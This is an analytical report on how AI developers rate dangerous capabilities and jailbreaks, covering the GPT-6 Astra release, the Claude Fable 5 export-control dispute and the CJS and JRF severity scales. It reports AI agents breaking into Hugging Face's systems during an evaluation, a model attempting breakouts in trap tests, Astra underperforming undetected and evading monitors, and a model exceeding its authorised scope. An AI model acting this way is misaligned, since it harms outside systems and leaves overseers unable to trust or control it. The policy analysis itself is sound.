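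Crossing a threshold triggers a less automatic response than it used to. Anthropic commits to keeping its existing protections against weapons misuse, but it won't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. This is a real problem because the total risk depends on every developer. But without that commitment, an outsider who learns that a model has crossed a threshold knows less about what Anthropic will do next.

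The policy compensates with Risk Reports, which must explain how a model's capabilities, the ways it could cause harm and the active safeguards fit together, assess the overall level of risk, and argue whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic (2026) describes them as reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". They address a deployment decision far more directly than a threshold does. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the added transparency but points out that the reports still rely largely on the company's own account. Anthropic has provided for outside review, and since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has had the power to approve the reviewers.

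An episode from February 2026 shows why Anthropic wanted a risk assessment that did not depend on the threshold. Its policy at the time required a written case about the danger of a model pursuing its own goals if the model crossed a certain level of research ability. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that level, but added that ruling it out had become difficult and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Otherwise, whether anyone outside the company saw the analysis would have depended on a borderline rating.

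| Framework | What a level asserts | Where likelihood enters | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model could significantly increase a known kind of severe harm | In the reasons for some thresholds, and in the review of safeguards | Security controls, and in some fields safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model could open a new route to severe harm | Mainly in the review of safeguards | Safeguards during development as well, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
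| Google DeepMind | The model could add expected harm on a severe scale | In the definition, without a number | A safety case review before release |
| Anthropic | The model has a dangerous ability, in one case combined with a certain use | In the standard for safeguards and in Risk Reports | Planned protections and a published argument |
| EU code | A measurable tier, defined at least by capabilities | In a required estimate, which may be qualitative | A decision on whether the risk is acceptable |

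### The study of 12 frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, scoring each framework on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

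One group of criteria concerned risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept. The researchers wanted companies to express it as a probability and a severity, and every company scored below 25 per cent. Most relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but that nobody outside can examine it or notice when the company relaxes it.

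They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best practice among the 12 on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who audits | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment, such as safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation, including tolerance | 17% | 28% |

A company with weak governance could improve a great deal by imitating its competitors, but even a company that copied everybody's best work in analysis and evaluation would score only 28 per cent there. The whole industry is therefore weak in analysis and evaluation, which fits the view that the methods for estimating these risks are still immature. That view is less convincing as a complete explanation, since a company can state how much risk it would accept before it can measure the risk well.

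The scores warrant some caution. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which built the cyberattack models described earlier, and they took their criteria largely from a framework that several of them had helped write. They scored what companies had written down, which may differ from what the companies do, and gave credit for having a commitment, regardless of its quality. They scored the documents before Anthropic introduced Risk Reports and OpenAI published its governance framework. Both companies would probably score higher on analysis now, although neither new document states a maximum probability of catastrophe.

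Stelling and colleagues note that California's law allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework. This could give companies a reason to keep their risk tolerances vague. A promise to keep the yearly probability of a defined harm below a stated figure is easier to break than a promise to minimise risk sufficiently, and violations are easier to detect.

### GPT-6 Astra, from "cannot rule out" to release

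OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest test so far of how a top rating affects a developer's decisions. Over four weeks in 2026, OpenAI went from restricting its own staff's work on the model to releasing it to the public, while the evidence that the model was dangerous became stronger.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from preliminary tests and expert assessments. It paused any internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements, isolated the model's test environments, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI therefore acted on the possibility of critical capabilities, much as the CVSS calculation treats missing information about a software flaw as the worst case.

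OpenAI's view of the danger had also changed because of a break-in in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not one of those agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the preliminary evidence about Astra as reasons for pausing part of the training of the company's latest models for two weeks, so the pause can't be attributed to the rating alone.

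OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Staff were expected to stop the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false.

On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical. The model had already scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but its training data might have included some of those flaws. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws, disclosed between June and August, in V8, a program that runs code inside web browsers. Astra took control far more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws. Experts also watched it build a complete attack on a hardened browser. The attack ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In a hardened operating system, Astra combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into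 full control.

This is strong evidence of ability, but it covers a browser and an operating system, while OpenAI's definition refers to "many" critical systems. Applying the definition therefore required judgement, and OpenAI presented the rating as a conclusion from the evidence as a whole.

The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but in August 2026 it announced that a revision was still to come. By the time OpenAI confirmed the rating, it had strengthened the safeguards and considered them sufficient for release. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the partial pause was the halt the framework requires, because OpenAI decides when its own standard has been met.

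### What set the terms of release

Three kinds of evidence beyond the rating shaped the release, the first of which was about misuse. In tests with prompts designed to get around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At those rates, about 85 of every 1,000 such requests would get past Astra and 410 would get past Sol, before any separate filter examined them.

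That comparison allows a rough calculation, assuming that attackers make the same number of requests to either model, the filters catch the same share of what gets through, and a successful attack does the same damage. Astra's better refusals outweigh its greater skill only if an answer from Astra is less than 4.8 times (410 ÷ 85) as likely to lead to a successful attack as an answer from Sol. OpenAI did not publish the actual ratio of these likelihoods. It could be far higher than 4.8 for hardened targets that Sol could hardly attack at all, which is a good reason for the additional filters and access limits.

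The refusal rates probably overstate the improvement somewhat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document published with the model, explains that its standard jailbreak prompts were written to defeat earlier models, which lowers those models' scores. To address the concern that Astra had simply learned to recognise the test, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking program it had not used in training.

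The second kind of evidence concerned what Astra does without a malicious user. OpenAI built tests, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model facing a very hard task could break into the surrounding systems instead of solving it. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that a lack of failures in such tests does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than its predecessor, which supports the caution.

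Some findings pointed towards more risk. According to OpenAI, Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because it has more control over the written reasoning that monitors read. When testers told it to perform badly, it could do so undetected, and when they told it to carry out sabotage, it sometimes evaded monitors. OpenAI saw this behaviour mostly when it asked for it. OpenAI added monitoring to all outside use in which the model operates tools, but the same results suggest that this monitoring would be least reliable against a model trying to evade it.

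The third consideration was access. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get the model first, followed within days by paying ChatGPT users and developers. OpenAI reserved the strongest cyber functions for a small group of trusted testers and planned to extend them later to people doing defensive security work. The published results on the V8 flaws came from a version with this access, so they do not show what an ordinary subscriber can get the model to do.

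OpenAI also accepted some disruption to legitimate users. It warned that the safeguards might slow or stop harmless work, including defensive security and long tasks unrelated to security, and that this would happen more often at first than it ultimately wanted.

The announcements of 1 and 3 September give no probability of severe harm, but they do show what OpenAI weighed instead: refusal rates, behaviour in traps, monitoring coverage and the choice of users. Anyone who disagreed with the release could dispute each of these, which they couldn't do if OpenAI had published only the rating "Critical".

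### GPT-6.1 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

OpenAI shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. Under OpenAI's framework, this finding belongs to the review of safeguards, where one accepted argument for a safe release is that a model consistently follows its instructions. It is not part of the High or Critical rating. A reader could not have predicted from the cyber ratings alone that OpenAI would withhold this model after releasing the previous one.

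Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, reports the model's capability levels and gives a separate judgement of the risk from misalignment, the danger that the model acts against its developer's intentions. A model can therefore rise on one measure and fall on the other, as OpenAI believes happened between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. The risk judgement is Anthropic's own, however, and is harder to check than a test score.

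### Levels as triggers

Developers can reasonably answer the complaint that their levels ignore likelihood by saying that a level triggers safeguards and is not meant to measure total risk. OpenAI's documents largely support this answer. OpenAI describes High and Critical as thresholds that map to specific operational commitments, and its framework stresses that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability. OpenAI also released Astra under a Critical rating, which it could not have done if it believed "Critical" meant "too risky to release."

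A trigger also has practical advantages. Developers can use it without forecasting how many criminals will attempt an attack, and they can start work early. OpenAI begins preparing safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold. Getting a credible estimate of likelihood could take longer than developing the model.

The reply works only if the second assessment explicitly addresses likelihood. Setting a threshold requires some judgment about likelihood, for the reasons given in the theoretical argument, and so does finding that safeguards are sufficient. If both judgments stay unstated, a developer can answer objections to the rating by pointing to the safeguards, and objections to the safeguards by pointing to the rating process. Stelling and colleagues propose pairing each danger threshold with a measurable standard for the safeguards and an explanation of why meeting it keeps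 the remaining risk below a stated tolerance. For example, OpenAI could commit in advance to a maximum share of harmful requests that may get through at Critical. It sets efficacy thresholds for individual safeguards, but its framework does not specify what they must be.

A trigger also determines which models get the second assessment. If a model falls short of OpenAI's thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action under the framework. That is reasonable when the threshold is low enough. But a model just below it, with published weights and millions of users, could carry more risk than a model just above it that a few vetted organisations use behind strong filters. OpenAI reduces this problem by testing models whose weights it plans to publish more aggressively, including with further training. The result is still a judgement about capability, and a model that stays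 below the thresholds does not need a Safeguards Report, in which OpenAI would have to assess the remaining risk.

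## The Claude Fable 5 dispute and the scales for rating jailbreaks

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to a model that its developer had already released with safeguards. The government acted because of a report of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. Officials and the developer disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and they had no common scale for rating it. About three weeks later the developer published a draft scale, and in November an industry body published another.

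### The order of 12 June

The jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reportedly came from researchers at Amazon. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), an article in a newsletter for security practitioners, the jailbreak got the model to identify software flaws and write code to exploit them. On 12 June the government put Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5 under export controls, which limit foreigners' access to a technology. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

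According to Resilient Cyber, the government was concerned that a jailbreak could turn a leading model into a tool for cyberattacks and so endanger national security. Anthropic disputed that this jailbreak gave attackers anything new. In its tests, several less capable models found the same flaws and produced the same demonstrations. These included OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic called the incident a borderline case involving routine defensive work.

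Both positions can be right. Code that exploits a serious flaw can do great damage, but withdrawing one model prevents little of that damage if attackers can get the code elsewhere. Suppose criminals using the jailbreak would cause $50 million of damage a year. If attackers responsible for 95 per cent of the damage would switch to another model, the suspension prevents $2.5 million. If no other model could help them, the suspension prevents the full $50 million, even though the severity of each attack is the same in both cases.

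Anthropic's argument had a gap, however, because its comparison covered only the flaws in the demonstration. A technique that draws ordinary output from a powerful model in one test might draw more capable output in the next. Until somebody had tried the technique on harder tasks, there was a case for assuming the worst, much as OpenAI did when it could not rule out critical capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. But that caution also meant that every legitimate user lost the model.

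Anthropic announced Fable 5's return on 30 June, 18 days after the order. It had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, a figure the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation independently confirmed. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the model was back worldwide by 3 July. The classifier did not change the model's underlying capability, so a rating of that capability would have been the same on 12 June and 3 July.

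Blocking one jailbreak technique does little to stop the next. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Developers and governments will therefore keep receiving reports like Amazon's, and they need a way to decide which ones justify withdrawing a model.

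### What counts as a failure of the safeguards

A jailbreak's severity depends partly on what the safeguards were meant to stop. In a post published after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic sorted cyber requests to the model into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a network by breaking in | Block it until Anthropic can limit it to trusted users |
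| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, analysing logs | Allow it, with occasional mistakes |

Anthropic blocks so much of the third category as a "safety margin". Requests get through only if they look very clearly safe, so the classifiers miss fewer dangerous ones. A prompt that gets a harmless task past this margin is technically a bypass, but it does far less damage than one that obtains working ransomware.

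Anthropic classes flaw-finding as low-risk if other widely available models could easily find the flaw, and high-risk otherwise, so its tests with weaker models would put the flaw-finding in Amazon's report in the low-risk category. But Amazon reportedly included exploit code as well, and Anthropic classes exploit writing as high-risk. "Routine defensive work" therefore describes the flaw-finding better than the exploit writing.

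### How Anthropic's scale works

Anthropic modelled its draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), on CVSS. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in its Glasswing programme so that developers and governments can discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms. The levels run from CJS-0 (Informational) through Low, Medium and High to CJS-4 (Critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

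An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores.

| Axis | What the assessor considers | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | No gain, score 0 | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused, score 4 |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single flaw, score 0 | Many different targets or tasks |
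| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret, score 0 | Already public, full score |

Capability gain concerns skill in cyberattack, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak that gives a security expert something new, but works only after days of careful prompting, scores high on gain and low on ease. Anthropic also lowers the gain score if the model produces many useless results among the good ones, because the attacker then needs the expertise to tell them apart.

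If capability gain is zero, the assessor rates the jailbreak CJS-0 without considering the other three axes. Anthropic's main argument in the Fable 5 dispute was that other public models could do everything the jailbreak made possible. If that was true, the jailbreak was CJS-0 under Anthropic's own scale. Comparing a model with existing tools is a sound way to measure uplift, and biology trials do the same when they give a control group internet access. But the assessor has to test the best result the technique can produce. If the assessor tests only the example in a report and finds no capability gain, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 before anyone considers breadth, the axis most likely to reveal that the example was unrepresentative.

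The sum sets the minimum level, and an assessor may assign a higher one. Anthropic's possible reasons for doing so include an output dangerous enough to require action on its own, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, and a weakness that will take a long time to fix. An assessor could also raise the level of a jailbreak that becomes more dangerous when combined with others.

This rule stops a developer from lowering its own rating after the scores are in. It also means that evidence that attackers have noticed a technique could raise the final level, but evidence that none of them want it could not lower it. In CVSS, threat evidence can only lower the score, so neither rule lets evidence about likelihood move a rating in both directions.

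Anthropic says that two of the axes in this severity scale, ease of weaponisation and discoverability, show "how quickly the jailbreak can become a real-world problem". They do not measure how bad the harm would be. If a researcher finds a jailbreak and tells only the developer, and someone posts it online a month later, its discoverability score rises from zero to the maximum. Its severity level may rise too, although an attack using it would do the same damage as before. The higher level usefully signals that the developer has less time, but a reader who sees only the level cannot tell whether the harm would be worse or could happen sooner.

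### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In two of its three imagined cases, someone jailbreaks a model that month and gets it to find the flaw. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found it then, so the jailbreak gives attackers a new capability and is rated above CJS-0. In the third case, someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets it to find the same flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even though the model does essentially the same thing in all three cases.

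This is the right comparison for deciding what to do about a single jailbreak. Blocking a present-day model from finding Log4Shell would protect nobody, because the information is already widely available. A CJS level also needs a date, because the baseline may have changed since the level was assigned.

The moving baseline understates risk when several developers' models have the same weakness. Suppose jailbreaks of three rival models all give the same help with attacks that cause $30 million of damage a year. Each developer can score its own jailbreak at zero gain because the other two models offer the same help. Each would be right that fixing only its own model prevents very little damage, since attackers would switch to another. Fixing all three might prevent most of the $30 million, but the zero ratings would give no developer a reason to do so.

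For the same reason, every rating can fall while the total risk rises. A new model with weak safeguards gives attackers another tool, so a jailbreak that unlocks the same capability in a better-protected model then counts as less of a gain. A single developer's CJS level is therefore a poor measure of the public's overall risk from jailbreaks.

### The Frontier Model Forum's scale

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework (JRF), which also covers cyber jailbreaks. The Forum's founding members are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* found the JRF strikingly similar to Anthropic's proposal, though it had no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the framework.

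The most important change is that the Forum labels capability gain and capability scope (how many kinds of task the jailbreak works on) as severity factors, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery as likelihood factors. It scores each factor from 0 to 3.

| Component | Half | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Severity | No better than existing models or tools | Close to what the model could do without safeguards |
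| Capability scope | Severity | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack work, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Likelihood | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Likelihood | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The total therefore runs from 0 to 12, and the final rating from low to critical. As in CJS, the baseline can change. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic. Black-market services already sell such attacks, so the gain is zero unless the model makes a better attack than the attacker could buy. A jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, and the Forum leaves such cases to a platform's ordinary policies and to standard cybersecurity ratings.

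The scale is clearer than CJS because it separates severity from likelihood, so a reader can see which half of the score changed. But the likelihood half contains no probability. A 2 for ease of discovery comes with no time period or estimate of how many people will look for the technique, so nobody can check it against later attacks the way they can check an EPSS forecast.

### What equal totals hide

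For the reasons given in the theoretical argument, adding ranks tracks risk only if every step on every scale multiplies the danger by about the same factor. The Forum's components differ too much to assume that. Jailbreaks with the same total can also differ in practical ways. The four numbers in the table stand for gain, scope, deployment and discovery.

| Profile | Severity half | Likelihood half | Total | Reasonable response |
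|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 0, 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | Keep the technique secret, redesign the safeguards, and watch for well-funded attackers |
| 2, 1, 2, 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | Add a filter for the affected tasks in the next update |
| 3, 0, 0, 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | Block the one affected task at once, since the technique is public |

A developer that treated the first jailbreak like the second would add a narrow filter to a model whose safeguards can fail in every domain. Reporting the severity and likelihood halves separately would prevent that mistake. But the second and third profiles have the same halves and differ in urgency, so the developer needs all four scores to tell them apart.

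The Forum has a rule that might distinguish some of these cases. Tom's Hardware reports that capability gain is the most important component and acts as "both a floor and a ceiling" for the other scores. This probably means that gain limits the final rating, so that a zero cancels the other scores and a high score guarantees some minimum rating. If gain limited each of the other scores from above and below, all four would have to be equal, and there would be no reason to score the other three.

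On that reading, the rule helps in some cases. A well-known trick that any novice can use for many tasks, but that barely improves on existing tools, could score 1 for gain and 3 on each of the other scales, for a total of 10 out of 12. A ceiling would keep it out of the top level. A floor might also place the first profile in the table above the second, because its gain is 3 rather than 2. But the first and third profiles have the same gain and the same total, so a rule that depends only on gain would still rate them the same. Ten different profiles have a gain of 3 and a total of 6.

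### Attackers, exposure and damage

Neither scale has a score for who is attacking. The ease scores describe how much skill or money an attacker needs, but the risk also depends on whether anyone with that skill or money is trying. A technique with the profile 3, 3, 0, 0 might pose almost no risk in a year with few attacks, but a great deal if a hostile state's hackers were looking for exactly that kind of technique.

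The scales also omit exposure, meaning how many people can use the affected model and what it can access. Resilient Cyber compares a jailbreak of a customer service chatbot with the same jailbreak of a model that has autonomous access to a company's production systems, where the possible damage is greater. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that Microsoft similarly recommends judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, rather than by the jailbreak technique alone.

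An older scale includes part of this. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score that counts how many vendors and models a technique affects:

score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors + 0.15 × share of models + 0.3 × share of subjects + 0.3 × fidelity)

"Subjects" are the kinds of harmful content the technique can obtain, and fidelity concerns the output. A technique that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80 per cent fidelity, scores 6.95. If it worked on only one vendor and one model, it would score 5.05. A widespread problem can therefore score higher than an isolated one, but the score counts a model with a thousand users the same as one with a hundred million. It also has no term for capability gain, so a technique that obtains useless information from every model could score high.

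The third omission is existing damage. CVSS has a value for flaws that attackers have already used, but neither jailbreak scale has a comparable component. Under CJS, an assessor could raise the level because of evidence of attacks, since Anthropic's list of reasons is open-ended, but is not required to.

Some of the missing information can be measured. The safety research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that works on more than three-quarters of harmful requests in a field. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes how researchers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques and ran 1,500 attacks on each of four models, covering cyberattacks and several kinds of weapons.

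| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

A cost in dollars is more useful than a rank because a reader can compare it with an attacker's budget. Almost anyone can afford $58. A hobbyist would probably not spend $14,200, but a ransomware group expecting a $1 million payment might. The figure for the two stronger models is a lower bound, and FAR.AI used a basic set of known attacks, so the result doesn't show that a determined expert would fail. It also doesn't contradict Amazon's report about Fable 5, because a jailbreak can work on some requests without being universal. The large gap between models also means that an attacker can switch to one that is cheaper to jailbreak, so every developer can score its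 own weakness as giving attackers zero gain.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the probability that a model's safeguards break within one attempt, though for chemical and biological misuse rather than cyberattack. In November 2026, the figure for requests about chemical weapons was 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, 50 attempts would have about a 51 per cent chance of at least one success against the first model and about 95 per cent against the second. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer may close the account before the fiftieth. Still, someone who knows roughly how many attempts to expect can combine that number with a measured rate, but not with a score of 0 to 3.

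Fixing a jailbreak can also block harmless work, which matters to the decision. In a separate report on cyber risk, the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers must weigh the benefits their models give to defenders, because many cyber abilities help both attackers and defenders. Neither jailbreak scale includes those benefits. Anthropic widened the safety margin for Fable 5 knowing that this would block more harmless work. The Resilient Cyber article reports that its author was using Fable 5 to look for recent research on jailbreaks when the classifier intervened and passed him to an older model. A high jailbreak rating could push a developer towards more blocking of this kind, though the rating doesn't measure the harmless work that would be lost.

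### The value of a shared scale in an emergency

These omissions matter less in the first hours after a report. At that point nobody knows who has the technique or what they plan to do with it, so a likelihood estimate would be mostly guesswork. But within hours or days an assessor can test what the jailbreak unlocks, whether it works on other tasks and whether using it takes expertise. If officials, Amazon and Anthropic had each scored the jailbreak on those questions in June, they could have quickly seen that they disagreed mainly about capability gain, and then run the technique on harder tasks to settle it.

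A common scale would also let outsiders compare problems across developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* criticizes developers for describing their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a new model with their previous one. Such a comparison can show improvement but not whether the new model is secure. Resilient Cyber says the worst outcome would be a separate scale for every company and regulator, and that software security suffered from similar confusion before CVSS.

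The same article gives a reason not to let the scale determine the response to a jailbreak. For years, US civilian agencies used CVSS severity scores to set deadlines for fixing software flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA replaced those rules with the SSVC decision tree in its directive BOD 26-04. If governments adopt a jailbreak scale and attach automatic restrictions to its top levels, they would return to the kind of rule that CISA has just abandoned. Resilient Cyber proposes adding deployment context to the scores, but predicts that most organisations won't do the extra work, as most did not with CVSS.

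### Who should assign the rating

Developers have an interest in low ratings for their own failures. A high rating could lose Anthropic weeks of sales, as the June order did, and Anthropic both wrote the first scale and ran the tests its defence relied on. Its results may still be right, but the capability gain score depends on which other tools the assessor compares and how hard the assessor tries to get the same result from them. A developer looking for reassurance could try harder with its rivals' models than an outsider would.

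Gleave and a colleague describe this problem in practice in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. They report that developers listen to findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetable for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, so researchers with fewer connections probably have more difficulty. According to the article, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks.

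Under CJS, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero on discoverability. Confidentiality makes misuse less likely, and responsible researchers usually want it, but it also prevents other experts from checking the remaining scores. Outsiders are therefore least able to verify the ratings that secrecy lowers most.

Removing developers from the process would create a different problem, because usually only they have a version of the model without safeguards. An assessor has to know what that version can do to give a JRF score of 3 for capability gain. A sensible arrangement is for the developer to supply access and test results while someone else assigns the scores.

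Resilient Cyber suggests that an independent standards group take over the scale, with OWASP's AIVSS project as the most natural choice. The article's author is a founding member of AIVSS, so he has an interest too. The founding members also include representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and of US government bodies such as NIST and the National Security Agency, so moving the scale there would reduce the developers' influence but not end it.

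*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have the government define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires, much as US agencies classify nuclear hazards and dangerous pathogens. Independent examiners inside the companies would check compliance. This would address the developers' conflict of interest, which may lead them to rate hazards too low to protect sales, but a government that expects blame for any attack may rate them too high. The proposed levels would also describe how dangerous a model is, and officials would still have to estimate how likely the danger is in a given release.

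The Forum plans to test version 1.0 of JRF on different jailbreaks, is accepting comments until 21 December 2026, and advises against relying on the ratings in the meantime. In the most informative trial, raters at rival companies and at an independent laboratory would score the same jailbreaks without seeing one another's scores. If their scores for capability gain differed as much as analysts' answers to some CVSS questions do, the scale would not have settled the argument over Fable 5.
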